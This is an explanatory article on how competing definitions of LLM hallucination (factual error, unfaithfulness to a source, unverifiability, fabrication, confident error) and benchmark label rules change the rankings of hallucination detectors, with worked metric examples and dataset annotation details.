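# How the Definition of Hallucination Changes the Ranking of Hallucination Detectors

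## What a detector ranking measures

A large language model produces text by predicting likely continuations. Researchers call its output hallucinated when it is false or has no support in the documents that came with the question. A hallucination detector is a program that checks an output and returns a score or a verdict on how likely it is to be hallucinated. The generator is the language model that produced the output. People who build systems on language models use detectors to hold back doubtful answers, pass them to a human reviewer, or trigger a new search for evidence.

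Papers that compare hallucination detectors usually rank them by score. A reader choosing a detector needs to know whether the top-ranked one will also do best in their own setting, such as checking summaries against patient records or catching references to nonexistent articles. That depends on what information the detector uses and how the researchers built the test, above all on whether they counted outputs as hallucinated for being false, unsupported by the source, or impossible to verify.

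### What each family of detectors has to work with

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to give a verdict on an output, using the text and the definition in its prompt. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) prints one such prompt in full. The judge receives an article, a question and an answer, may use only the article, and must call the answer hallucinated if the article doesn't support every substantive claim in it. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 16 detectors, gets its labels from a judge with a different prompt, which lists acceptable answers and has the judge accept any output that matches one of them. If a true answer is on the list but missing from the article, the same model could reject it under the first prompt and accept it under the second.

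Training fits a judge more closely to one test. *SIRIN* (Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors on RAGTruth, a collection of model outputs in which experts marked the claims that the source text does not support. On its question-answering part, the small model Qwen3-4B reached an AUROC of 0.761 with a prompt alone and 0.935 after training on labelled examples, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Some of that gain may come from a closer fit to what RAGTruth's annotators count as unsupported, and that part may not carry over to other annotators' labels.

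An entailment model takes two texts and predicts whether the first supports the second, contradicts it, or does neither. It tests support directly when the first text is a source document and the second is a claim from the output. *MiniCheck* (2024) describes an entailment model with 770 million parameters that matched GPT-4's accuracy at checking claims against documents, at one four-hundredth of the cost. Because such a model checks claims only against the document, a claim that copies a mistake from the document is fully supported and passes.

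Sampling methods need no document at all. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, started from the idea that a generator that has learned a fact will keep repeating it, while invented details will vary from one attempt to the next. Their method draws 20 further responses to the same prompt and compares each sentence of the original with all of them. In one version an entailment model does the comparing, and the score of sentence $r_i$ is the average probability of contradiction over the $N$ samples $S^1,\dots,S^N$:

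$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} P(\text{contradict}\mid r_i, S^n)$$

If 15 of the 20 samples flatly contradict the sentence and five support it, the score is 0.75. This is the same operation as document checking, except that the sentence is compared with other output from the same generator. A low score therefore means only that the generator is consistent, whether or not any source supports the sentence.

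Semantic entropy (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*) applies the same principle to short answers. The method samples ten answers, puts two in the same cluster when each entails the other, and computes the entropy of the clusters, $-\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, where $p_c$ is the probability of cluster $c$. The entropy is 0 when all ten answers have the same meaning and 0.69 when they split evenly between two meanings. In one example, a model asked for the molecular target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. Farquhar and colleagues built the method for arbitrary errors like this, and they state that it does not help when a model is wrong in the same way every time, for instance because its training data contained a common misconception. *SAC3* (2023) tries to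 fix this by adding rephrased questions and a second model to the comparison. In its example, the second model contradicts the first by correctly stating that 3691 is prime. The evidence is still agreement among models, however, and *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how benchmarks shape detector scores, calls consistency "only an indirect proxy for factual support".

Likelihood methods use the probabilities that the generator assigned to its own words. Perplexity, the standard example, is

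$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)\Big)$$

for an answer of $T$ tokens (words or pieces of words) $y_1,\dots,y_T$ to a prompt $x$. If every token had probability 0.5, perplexity is 2; if every token had probability 0.9, it is 1.11. The score costs little because it needs no extra samples, but its meaning changes with the prompt. Ansari and Agrahari (2026), in *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, studied it in retrieval-augmented generation, where a search step fetches passages and the generator answers from them. They prompted models to write answers with one unsupported detail, such as a changed date, and matched these for length with faithful answers. Perplexity separated the two with an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.91 in all eight combinations of model and dataset.

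They then let the models answer freely with only the top-ranked passage. In two of the combinations the AUROC fell to 0.285 and 0.200. Values that far below 0.5 mean that unsupported answers tended to be *more* probable than supported ones, because the generator was fluently completing the answer from its training rather than from the passage. A second passage brought both figures back to about 0.75. The low values are imprecise, since each rests on 100 answers, of which only seven were supported in one case, but both confidence intervals lie wholly below 0.5. The high values are probably also due in part to the design, because the model was unlikely to write a date that had been altered on instruction. On the naturally occurring errors in RAGTruth's question-answering part, perplexity averaged only 0.584. Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *INTRYGUE*, report the opposite fault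 in entropy, a related measure, which can give high uncertainty scores to correct answers that rest on the supplied text.

The last family consists of classifiers, usually called probes, that take the generator's internal activations as input. Li and colleagues implement one probe, SAPLMA, as a small neural network fitted to training examples from each dataset, labelled 1 for hallucinated and 0 for correct. Activations can contain information that the wording and the token probabilities do not. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) found that internal signals were the best of the uncertainty signals they compared at detecting confident errors that persist across every rephrasing of the question. But a supervised probe's only definition of hallucination is its training labels. If those labels mark factual errors, its score estimates factual error and is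 the wrong measure of whether a summary is faithful to its source.

### From outputs to a ranking

To compare detectors, Li and colleagues ran four open models on 17 datasets, including trivia questions, news summaries, school mathematics and programming tasks. For each item, they prompted the model for one main response, plus five extra samples for the detectors that need them. GPT-4o-mini then compared each response with the dataset's reference answers and labelled it correct, hallucinated or abstaining. They discarded the abstentions and divided each dataset into training, validation and test parts. They then ran every detector on the same responses and computed an AUROC for each, which determines its place in the ranking.

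The detector supplies only the scoring step, while the test sets the items, the generator, the label rule (the procedure that decides which outputs count as hallucinated) and the metric. Changing any one of these parts of the test can reorder the ranking, as results on the RAGTruth prompts show for the generator. With Llama-3.1-8B as the generator, the probe PRISM ranked first of 17 entries with 0.802, and the probe MIND ranked tenth with 0.652. With Qwen3-8B, MIND ranked first with 0.792 and PRISM ranked ninth with 0.603.

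On Llama-3.2-3B, detectors with more access to the generator scored about the same on average as those with less. Detectors that use only text averaged 0.661, those that use token probabilities 0.665, and those that use internal states 0.659.

### Four numbers

Suppose a detector scores five outputs. Two are hallucinated, with scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three are sound, with scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2.

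AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated output scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one. There are six such pairs here. The detector orders all but one (0.4 against 0.6) correctly, so its AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

Computing F1 requires a threshold above which the detector flags an output. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are hallucinated, recall is the share of hallucinated outputs that are flagged, and F1 is their harmonic mean, $2PR/(P+R)$. With the threshold at 0.5, the detector flags the outputs at 0.9 and 0.6, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. With the threshold at 0.35, it also flags the output at 0.4, which raises precision to 2/3, recall to 1 and F1 to 0.8. Changing the threshold does not change the detector's scores or its AUROC.

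This matters in published tables. Parchiev and colleagues chose their thresholds on training data and reported both metrics for three probes on RAGTruth's question-answering part:

| Probe | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| CatBoost ensemble | 0.880 | 0.530 |
| CatBoost probe | 0.879 | 0.562 |
| Attention-pooling probe | 0.869 | 0.606 |

The order by F1 is the exact reverse of the order by AUROC, though the AUROC gaps are tiny. A reader who plans to block every answer above a fixed score would do better to use F1, provided the threshold suits their data. AUROC is more useful for reviewing answers in order from most to least suspicious.

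Cohen's kappa describes the labels, measuring how far two labellers agree beyond chance. If $p_o$ is the share of outputs on which they agree and $p_e$ the share expected by chance, kappa is $(p_o-p_e)/(1-p_e)$. Suppose two people label ten outputs, each calls five hallucinated, and they agree on eight. Chance agreement is 0.5, so kappa is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. If each instead calls only one output hallucinated, and they pick different ones, they still agree on eight, but chance agreement is 0.82 and kappa is about −0.11. When a dataset has few hallucinations, raw agreement can be high even if the labellers never agree on which outputs are hallucinated. For the 201 sentences that had two annotators, Manakul and colleagues report a kappa of 0.595 for three grades of accuracy and 0.748 after merging the two inaccurate grades.

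Spearman's rho compares two rankings. Without ties it equals $1-6\sum d^2/(n(n^2-1))$, where $n$ is the number of items and $d$ is the difference between an item's two ranks. If four detectors finish in the order A, B, C, D on one test and B, A, C, D on another, the squared differences add up to 2 and rho is 0.8. If the second order is A, B, D, C instead, rho is again 0.8. The top detector changes in the first case but not in the second, so a high rho does not show that two tests agree on the best detector. Rho also applies to any two quantities that can be ranked. Ansari and Agrahari found a rho of −0.805 between the share of unsupported answers in a sample and the AUROC of perplexity on it, so perplexity tended to do worse on samples with a larger share of unsupported answers.

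### A score belongs to a detector and a benchmark together

Farquhar and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.687 for a classifier that uses the model's internal states, across 30 combinations of task and model. Li and colleagues measured 0.625 for semantic entropy and 0.810 for SAPLMA, another classifier of this kind, on question answering with Llama-3.1-8B. Neither result refutes the other, because the two groups used different generators, questions, labels and classifiers, and one drew ten samples while the other drew five.

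Belikova and Rykov put this dependence into a formula. The score of a detector $d$ on a benchmark $B$ is

$$S(d;B)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,E,\ell)\sim D_B}\big[\mu_B(\hat\ell,\ell)\big],\qquad \hat\ell=\Pi_{B\leftarrow d}\big(d(x,y,E)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ is the generator's output, $E$ is the evidence available for judging $y$, and $\ell$ is the label of $y$. The detector's prediction of $\ell$ is $\hat\ell$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the test items. The benchmark has six components, $B=(D,p,g,\mathcal{L},\lambda,\mu)$, and the seventh symbol in the table, $\Pi$, connects the benchmark to the detector.

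| Symbol | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| $D$ | The distribution of test items | Trivia answers from one generator; news summaries from several |
| $p$ | Provenance: how the errors came about | Errors from ordinary use; errors provoked by withholding context; errors inserted on purpose |
| $g$ | Granularity: the unit that carries a label | A whole response; a stretch of text; a single claim |
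| $\mathcal{L}$ | The set of possible labels | Hallucinated or not; supported, contradicted or undetermined |
| $\lambda$ | The label rule | Experts compare claims with a passage; a judge compares answers with a reference |
| $\mu$ | The metric | AUROC; F1 |
| $\Pi$ | The conversion of the detector's output into the benchmark's format | A threshold; a way of combining sentence scores |

Strictly, an average over single outputs suits a metric such as accuracy. AUROC compares pairs of outputs and F1 pools counts over the whole test set, so for those two $\mu$ must apply to the whole set at once. The dependence on $B$ is the same either way.

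The conversion $\Pi$ is easy to overlook because papers often describe it in an appendix. For example, SelfCheckGPT scores sentences, while Li and colleagues label whole responses. To score a response, they take the highest sentence score for the entailment version of SelfCheckGPT and the average for a version based on text similarity. A response with one sentence at 0.9 and nine at 0.1 scores 0.9 if they take the highest and 0.18 if they take the average.

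Belikova and Rykov conclude that scores from two benchmarks are directly comparable only when the benchmarks are sufficiently compatible in what the labels mean, the unit, the label set, the conversion, the metric and the items. The label rule $\lambda$ deserves particular attention because changing it alone can reverse a ranking. In the following invented case, an entailment model checks four statements against a document, and an LLM judge checks the same four against general knowledge without the document.

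| Statement | Entailment model's score | Judge's score | Factual error | Unfaithful to the document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, and in the document | 0.2 | 0.2 | no | no |
| True, but not in the document | 0.8 | 0.1 | no | yes |
| False, but copied from the document | 0.1 | 0.8 | yes | no |
| False, and not in the document | 0.9 | 0.9 | yes | yes |

The entailment model has an AUROC of 1 and the judge 0.5 if "hallucinated" means unfaithful, and these scores swap if it means factually wrong. How much a real ranking changes depends on how many outputs resemble the two middle rows. A test set with no such outputs would have the same labels, and therefore the same ranking, under both definitions.

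## Choosing a definition of hallucination

Papers also use definitions of hallucination other than factual error and unfaithfulness. Kim and colleagues read 91 papers on text models from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025, all with "hallucination" in the title, and sorted them by how they define the word. Of these papers, 40% counted any factual error, 35% only an error that the model states confidently or plausibly, 21% output that is unfaithful to a supplied text, and 4% output that contradicts itself. Two papers picked at random from the set would use different definitions about two times in three. Kim and colleagues have no separate group for unverifiability or fabrication, but many papers treat them as kinds of hallucination.

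### What each definition is good for

A factual error is a false statement about the world. Most people who ask a general chatbot a question want to avoid such errors, and they don't care which document the model relied on. The definition also covers mistakes that a check against the source would miss, such as a wrong figure that the model copied correctly from a bad report.

Defining hallucination as factual error makes it hard to label, because somebody has to know the truth. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, a benchmark of how often language models hallucinate, object that factuality needs an outside authority, which can be hard to define and sometimes controversial. Facts also change. In one of their examples, a model whose training data stop in September 2023 names Tokyo as the most recent host of the Summer Olympics, which was correct until the Paris games of 2024. A test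 set labelled for factual error therefore needs a date, and its labels must be updated. The definition suits open-domain question answering, where there is no supplied document to be faithful to.

Unfaithfulness is the older idea. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan et al., 2020) calls a summary hallucinated if any part of it lacks support in the input document. Paraphrases and inferences from the document are allowed. The main advantage of this definition is that all labellers look at the same limited evidence. Some tasks also require a summary to include only what the document supports. If a summary of a patient's record adds a common side effect of the patient's drug, the addition may be true of the drug but still lead a doctor to believe that this patient had the side effect.

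If everything missing from the source counts as hallucination, so does useful knowledge. Maynez and colleagues accepted additions that are true and improve the summary, and gave the example of a sports report whose writer understands the game. To measure how often additions were true, they had three annotators check each of 2,500 one-sentence summaries, written by journalists or by four systems, against the BBC article it summarized. More than 70% of the summaries contained hallucinations, and over 90% of the hallucinations that added material from outside the article were erroneous.

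For those systems, then, an unfaithful addition was nearly always false too, so the choice between the two definitions mattered little for that class of error. But the systems pretrained on large amounts of text had the highest share of true additions. Current generators store far more factual knowledge than the models of 2020, so the two definitions probably give different labels more often now, and the 90% figure is no guide to a test set built today.

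Unverifiable statements are those that the available evidence neither supports nor refutes. The best argument for counting them as hallucinations is that an editor or lawyer who must trace every claim to a source can't use an untraceable claim any more than a false one. Labellers also don't have to guess whether such statements are true. The weakness of this definition is that the label depends on how hard the labeller looks. Almost every statement is unverifiable against a two-word reference, but much of what was unverifiable turns out to be true or false when the labeller has good sources and a few hours to search. A test that uses this definition has to fix the evidence and the search effort in advance. "Unverifiable" works best as a third label beside "supported" and "contradicted", for instance to decide which statements to send to a human checker.

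Fabrication, in the narrow sense, means inventing something that doesn't exist, such as a person, a court case or a book. Bang and colleagues test for it with questions about invented entities. One question is about a nonexistent Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse, and a model fails if it describes the store's "unique collections of novel". Existence is often easier to check than truth in general, because catalogues and registers are available. Fabrication can also cause serious harm. *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) mentions a lawyer who used ChatGPT to draft a legal document that contained an invented precedent. The definition suits citations and case law, where a separate literature classifies the errors in more detail. It is too narrow for most other uses, since it excludes errors such as a wrong date for a real event. The word is also ambiguous, since about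 40% of researchers in an earlier survey that Kim and colleagues cite preferred "fabrication" as a name for hallucination as a whole.

Kim and colleagues argue for defining hallucination as confident error, meaning a wrong answer in which the model expresses no uncertainty. An answer like "maybe 1823, but I'm not sure" gives the reader a cue to look it up, which a bare "1823" doesn't. If hedged wrong answers also count as hallucinations, a detector can score well by picking out admissions of doubt, which readers can see without a detector. Of the 24 first authors of hallucination papers they surveyed, 23 agreed that hallucination and uncertainty should be kept apart, but only four said their own work had done so. The sample is small, but the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

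The proposal is harder to apply than it sounds. Kim and colleagues attach their labels to questions, not to single responses. They put the same question to the model in many forms, changing the wording, the instructions and the sampling settings. If the original answer is not correct, the question gets one of three labels:

- semantic illusion, if any other form of the question draws the correct answer;
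- confabulation, if every answer is wrong and none expresses doubt;
- expressed uncertainty, if no answer is correct and at least one expresses doubt.

Only the first two count as hallucinations. Taken literally, these rules have odd results. A model that replies "I don't know" to the original question but gets a rephrased version right has hallucinated, because its response counts as a semantic illusion. A model that gives a wrong answer has not hallucinated if it never gets the answer right and admits doubt under one other phrasing. The labels also depend on the instructions. When Kim and colleagues added an instruction inviting the models to say "I don't know", expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32% of the missed questions. A reader who wants to catch confident wrong answers should label the response that the user will see.

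A definition that excludes hedged errors only makes sense if someone reads the hedge. If a second program extracts only "1823" from the answer and writes it to a database, the hedged error does as much damage as a confident one.

### Faithfulness and correctness as formulas

Question-answering tests blur the first two definitions in a particular way, because the only "source" is often a reference answer a few words long. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, wrote the two criteria out. Let $a$ be the generator's answer, $R$ the set of reference answers, and $\text{claims}(a)$ the separate factual claims in $a$. The notation $R \models c$ means that the reference gives sufficient evidence for claim $c$, and $R \models \neg c$ that it contradicts $c$. Reference faithfulness is then

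$$y_{\text{faith}}(a,R)=\mathbf{1}\big[\exists c\in \text{claims}(a): R\not\models c\big]$$

and factual correctness is

$$y_{\text{fact}}(a,R)=\mathbf{1}\big[\exists c\in \text{claims}(a): \text{wrong}(c)\,\lor\, R\models\neg c\big],\qquad \text{wrong}(c)=\text{verifiable}(c)\land\neg\text{true}(c)$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1, meaning hallucinated, when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The first formula gives 1 if at least one claim lacks support in the reference. The second gives 1 only if at least one claim contradicts the reference or is an untrue specific detail, such as a name or a date.

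Valjakka and colleagues consider four standard cases. Both formulas assign 0 to a bare correct answer and 1 to a wrong answer or a correct answer with a false detail added. They differ on the fourth case, a correct answer with a true addition that the reference lacks. The addition has no support in $R$, so $y_{\text{faith}}=1$, but it is true and contradicts nothing, so $y_{\text{fact}}=0$.

This disagreement goes in only one direction if everything in the reference is true. A claim that is false or contradicts the reference cannot follow from true statements, so whenever $y_{\text{fact}}$ is 1, $y_{\text{faith}}$ is also 1, but the reverse does not hold. Someone who wants factual labels but mistakenly applies the faithfulness rule will therefore add hallucinations to the test set without removing any, and the extra ones will come mostly from generators that tend to elaborate. Valjakka and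 colleagues saw this pattern when they compared automatic labels with human ones on 900 answers.

However, if the reference is wrong, a true answer contradicts it and both formulas assign that answer 1, so even $y_{\text{fact}}$ is not purely a measure of truth. Bang and colleagues report incorrect reference answers in TruthfulQA, a widely used set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

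Valjakka and colleagues accept that people often want faithfulness rather than correctness in summarization and in answers from retrieved passages. In those tasks, somebody chose the source text for its content, and the absence of a fact from it may be meaningful. In a trivia dataset that lists "Paris" as the capital of France, the absence of other facts about Paris has no such meaning.

### One question under five definitions

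Suppose the question is who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, and the reference answer is just "Jane Austen". Five generators all name Austen, and each adds something. Three facts are relevant to judging the additions: the novel came out in 1813, no surviving record describes the weather when Austen began it, and *The Lanterns of Meryton* is an invented title. In the table, the labeller uses only the reference to judge faithfulness but may consult a good library for the other judgements.

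| Answer | Factual error | Unfaithful to the reference | Unverifiable | Fabrication | Confident error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jane Austen, in 1813 | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Jane Austen, in 1823 | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Jane Austen, who began it on a rainy morning | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Jane Austen, who also wrote *The Lanterns of Meryton* | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Jane Austen, perhaps in 1823, but I'm not sure | depends on the rule for hedges | yes | no | no | no |

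These five answers have a hallucination rate of 100% under one definition and 20% under two others. The rate would be 0% if a grader checked only whether each answer names Jane Austen, as in ordinary quiz scoring.

The rainy morning row is hard to label because the formula can be read in two ways. Valjakka and colleagues' annotators gave a 1 only to details they judged false, so this answer is sound under their protocol. But a stricter reader could take $\neg\text{true}(c)$ in the printed formula to include "not shown to be true" and label the answer hallucinated. The row is also a second kind of case where the two formulas give different labels, since the reference doesn't support the detail and nothing refutes it. Anyone who adopts the formula should say which reading they follow.

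The label for the invented novel also depends on the evidence available. A complete list of Austen's works would show that she didn't write it, but a labeller with only a partial list might have to call it unverifiable, because the list could have left it out.

It is debatable whether one false detail should make an otherwise correct answer count as a hallucination. One reason to think it should comes from Nahar and colleagues, who showed 419 people answers in three versions: genuine, subtly fabricated, and grossly fabricated. People rated the genuine answers most accurate and the gross fabrications least. A small falsehood in a good answer is therefore more believable than a large one, so readers are more likely to need help spotting it. A 2023 model wrote the answers and was told to fabricate the false versions, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current systems, though its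 direction is unsurprising.

SelfCheckGPT and an entailment model that sees only "Jane Austen" should disagree about the true date. SelfCheckGPT should give it a low score if the generator has learned it, while the entailment model should give it a high one. Both would probably give the rainy morning a high score, because a second attempt probably wouldn't mention rain and "Jane Austen" doesn't entail it. Under factual-error labels, those high scores would count as mistakes for both detectors.

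### Intrinsic and extrinsic

Many papers divide hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic instead of using the words "unfaithful" and "unverifiable". Papers define "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" in at least three incompatible ways.

In 2020, Maynez and colleagues divided hallucinations in summaries into intrinsic and extrinsic by where the material comes from, regardless of whether it contradicts the document. An intrinsic hallucination misuses terms or concepts from the document, while an extrinsic one adds material that isn't in it.

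Two years later, the *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), by Ziwei Ji and colleagues, established a different split, which later papers restate. *HAD* (2025), a paper on training hallucination detectors, defines intrinsic hallucinations as those where "the output contradicts the source content" and extrinsic ones as those that cannot be verified from the source. Papers soon mixed the two versions. *Challenges in Domain-Specific Abstractive Summarization and How to Overcome them* (2023) cites Maynez and colleagues for what a hallucination is, but separates the two types by whether the output contradicts the source. If the document mentions an earthquake in 2020, changing the date to 2015 is intrinsic, and adding a flood it never mentions is extrinsic.

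Bang and colleagues then redefined intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination for language models that often have no source document. Later papers sometimes misreport the new definitions, which are quoted here. An extrinsic hallucination is "a generation which is not consistent with the *training data*", and the input can neither support nor refute it. An intrinsic hallucination is one "not consistent with the *input context*", which includes content that the input merely fails to support. The abstract of the conference version, *HalluLens* (2025), likewise describes extrinsic hallucinations as content that "deviates from training data".

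An example article from Maynez and colleagues shows how much the three definitions differ. It reports that Zac Goldsmith will run for mayor of London, probably against Sadiq Khan. The labels in the first column are from Maynez and colleagues, and the other two columns apply the later definitions to the same phrases.

| Phrase in a summary | By origin of the material (Maynez and colleagues) | By contradiction | By training data or input (Bang and colleagues) |
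|---|---|---|---|
| "Nigel Goldsmith", for Zac Goldsmith | extrinsic | intrinsic | intrinsic |
| "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", which the article does not confirm | intrinsic | extrinsic | intrinsic, and perhaps extrinsic too |
| "2016" as the year of the election, true but not in the article | extrinsic | extrinsic | intrinsic |

No two columns label all three phrases the same way. The first two disagree on two of the phrases, and the third disagrees with both of them on "2016". A detector that is "good at extrinsic hallucinations" might therefore be good at spotting material from outside the source, claims that the source leaves open, or departures from training data.

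A dataset's class can also depend on which version of the definition is used. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) follows the newest version and classifies RAGTruth as intrinsic. But RAGTruth's annotators marked unsupported claims as well as contradicted ones, and the unsupported claims would be extrinsic under the version based on contradiction.

Bang and colleagues made this change to separate hallucination from factuality, because the two call for different remedies. Teaching a model to decline when it doesn't know the answer reduces hallucination but adds no knowledge. Under their definition, the outdated answer about Tokyo is not a hallucination, because it matches the training data. In another example, a user supplies a document stating that the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document.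 A model that answers "Paris" has hallucinated, even though that is where they were held.

This is a sensible way for a company that trains models to sort faults, but it serves users less well because it excludes any falsehood that the training data support. It is also hard for outsiders to apply, because few people can search a model's training data. Bang and colleagues work around this by writing questions from Wikipedia, which they assume most advanced models have trained on, and by asking about things that don't exist. The labels for their Wikipedia questions are therefore close to factual-error labels, with Wikipedia as the authority. The audit by Kim and colleagues lists *HalluLens* under "any factual error", a definition that Bang and colleagues reject, so the percentages at the start of this section are best treated as approximate.

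### A unified definition and what it leaves open

In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) try to combine the competing definitions into one. They start with a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, a model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summarization might call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on open-domain questions might not, because it is true.

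Their answer is that both researchers use the same definition with different settings. Each evaluation has a reference world $W$, which fixes what is true for the purposes of the test. It could be a document, a database, the state of a web page or the real world. A view $V$ picks out the part of that world that is relevant to the input and available to the model. A conflict policy $P$ decides which source wins when two disagree. Together these yield a truth function $T_{W,P}(x,c)$, which marks each claim $c$ made in response to input $x$ as true, false or unknown. With $C(y)$ for the set of claims in output $y$, the output hallucinates if and only if

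$$\exists c\in C(y): T_{W,P}(x,c)=\text{false}$$

The settings change which outputs count as hallucinations. *A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation* (Qi, Gui and colleagues, 2024) describes a source document that wrongly gives the title of the album "1989" as "1988". A summary that repeats "1988" is faithful to the document but false, while one that corrects the title is true but unfaithful. The correction is the hallucination if $P$ puts the document first, and the repetition is if $P$ puts the world first. Two teams that wrote down their policy would see why their labels differ. Liu and colleagues also show that the scheme extends beyond text. For example, an agent that tries to click a "Submit" button on a page that has only "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel" has made a false claim about its world.

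But the scheme does not determine which policy the two teams should prefer. Liu and colleagues do not claim that every task has a single correct order of precedence among sources, and they let the test designer decide how to split an output into claims. They add that for open questions, $W$ must be a bounded, dated source, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia, so a label records agreement with that source rather than truth.

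This definition also differs from $y_{\text{faith}}$ when the source neither confirms nor denies a claim, which is the case that divides the two formulas above. Suppose the answer is "Jane Austen, in 1813" and $W$ is the two-word reference. The reference does not mention the date, so the date's truth value is unknown and the answer does not count as a hallucination, although it does under $y_{\text{faith}}$. The same is true of "2016" in the London summary, which Maynez and colleagues counted as a hallucination. To recover these older definitions, a designer has to add a rule that whatever the source omits is false.

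Liu and colleagues come close to treating a source's silence as denial in their news summary example, where they stipulate that the article is a "complete and authoritative description of the events". They do not apply this rule two examples later, when a model invents a population for Freedonia, a country from a Marx Brothers film, and the claim counts as unknown. Whether to treat silence as denial is therefore another setting, and it may be the most important one for choosing a detector, because it determines whether true claims that are missing from the source count as hallucinations.

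The scheme also accounts for confidence only partly. Liu and colleagues want to reserve "hallucination" for a mistaken picture of the world, and to exclude cases where a model is aware of its uncertainty but has learned to sound sure. But the formula doesn't include what the model believes, so it counts a false claim as a hallucination in both cases. It doesn't cover a hedged claim such as "X is likely true" unless the model gives a numerical probability.

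Under the proposal, every benchmark should include a short form stating its label rules, which is much more than most papers offer. A reader can then see that two rankings rest on different labels without reconstructing the rules from examples, although the dispute over what hallucination is remains unsettled.

### Questions to answer before looking at a ranking

Someone choosing a detector can fill in much the same form. Trying each question on a few real outputs helps, because answers that seem obvious in the abstract often change after a borderline case.

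1. What evidence would settle an argument about an output? If it is a document that the user supplied, the definition should be unfaithfulness. If it is the state of the world, the definition should be factual error, and somebody must choose the reference works and their date.
2. When the document is wrong, should the model repeat it or correct it? A summary of a witness statement should keep the witness's mistakes. A travel assistant that reads an outdated timetable should not.
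3. Is a true addition welcome? This question separates $y_{\text{faith}}$ from $y_{\text{fact}}$. For a trivia assistant the answer is usually yes, and for a summary of a medical record usually no.
4. What should happen to claims that the evidence leaves open? They can pass, fail, or go to a person as a class of their own. If they go to a person, a test with only two labels cannot show how well a detector finds them.
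5. Does a hedge make an error acceptable? It may if a human reads the full answer, and it does not if software strips the hedge away.
6. Does one false detail spoil a correct answer? If so, a test that only compares the main answer with a reference will miss many of the errors that matter.
7. Is inventing a thing worse than getting a real thing wrong? Where it is, as with citations and court cases, fabrication needs its own label and its own score, because a detector can do well on errors in general and still miss most of the inventions.

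## Finding out which definition a dataset uses

Anyone who has chosen a definition still has to find a test set whose labels follow it, and dataset names don't help much. Despite its name, *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu et al., 2024) labels true statements as hallucinated when the supplied passages don't contain them. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna et al., 2023) measures how much of a biography Wikipedia supports, which is not quite the same as how much of it is factual. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) does judge answers by whether they are true, but it counts "I have no comment" as a truthful answer to any question.

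### Labels and instructions

The list of labels is the natural place to start, followed by the evidence the annotators could consult and their instructions for borderline cases. These instructions are often in an appendix, and sometimes they are the only part of the paper that shows which definition the dataset uses.

The annotation guidelines for TRIVIA+, the dataset released with *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, show that it defines hallucination as unfaithfulness to a source. The dataset contains 3,224 answers that three models gave to questions accompanied by an article. Annotators labelled each sentence Supported, Contradicted, Not Mentioned or Supplementary. Supplementary is for remarks that make no claim relevant to the question, such as "The answer is based on my understanding of the article". If a sentence is clearly wrong but the article supports it, the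 annotator must choose Supported. If an answer calls Pete Docter the Chief Creative Officer of Pixar and the article only calls him "Docter", the label is Not Mentioned, even though the title is correct. There is one small exception to relying on the article alone, which is that annotators may look up general terms and concepts online, though not specific events, dates or people.

RAGTruth uses nearly the same definition but lets users relax it. Niu and colleagues had six models answer questions from three retrieved passages, summarize news, and describe local businesses from structured data. Annotators marked hallucinated spans (stretches of text) as conflict with the source or "baseless information", and each as evident or subtle. In one answer, for example, a recipe's instruction to stir in onions became "cooked onions", which is subtle baseless information. Additions that may be true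 also count as hallucinated, because Niu and colleagues expect models to get detailed facts wrong and rely on outdated knowledge. But an extra tag identifies these spans, which make up 13% of all hallucinated spans and 29% of those in question answering.

Removing the tagged spans brings the labels closer to factual error. They still wouldn't match it, because a tagged statement may be true but wasn't necessarily confirmed. Annotators also had no reason to mark a falsehood that a model copied correctly from the passages.

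A less obvious rule in RAGTruth is that a blank field in the business data doesn't mean "no". When a model wrote that a restaurant didn't take reservations because that field was empty, the annotators marked the claim as baseless information. This rule accounts for 209 of the 354 hallucinated spans in GPT-4's business descriptions, so a reader who thinks a blank does mean "no" would count fewer than half as many errors for GPT-4 on this task. An LLM judge that isn't given the rule could score much lower on these descriptions even if it interprets everything else correctly.

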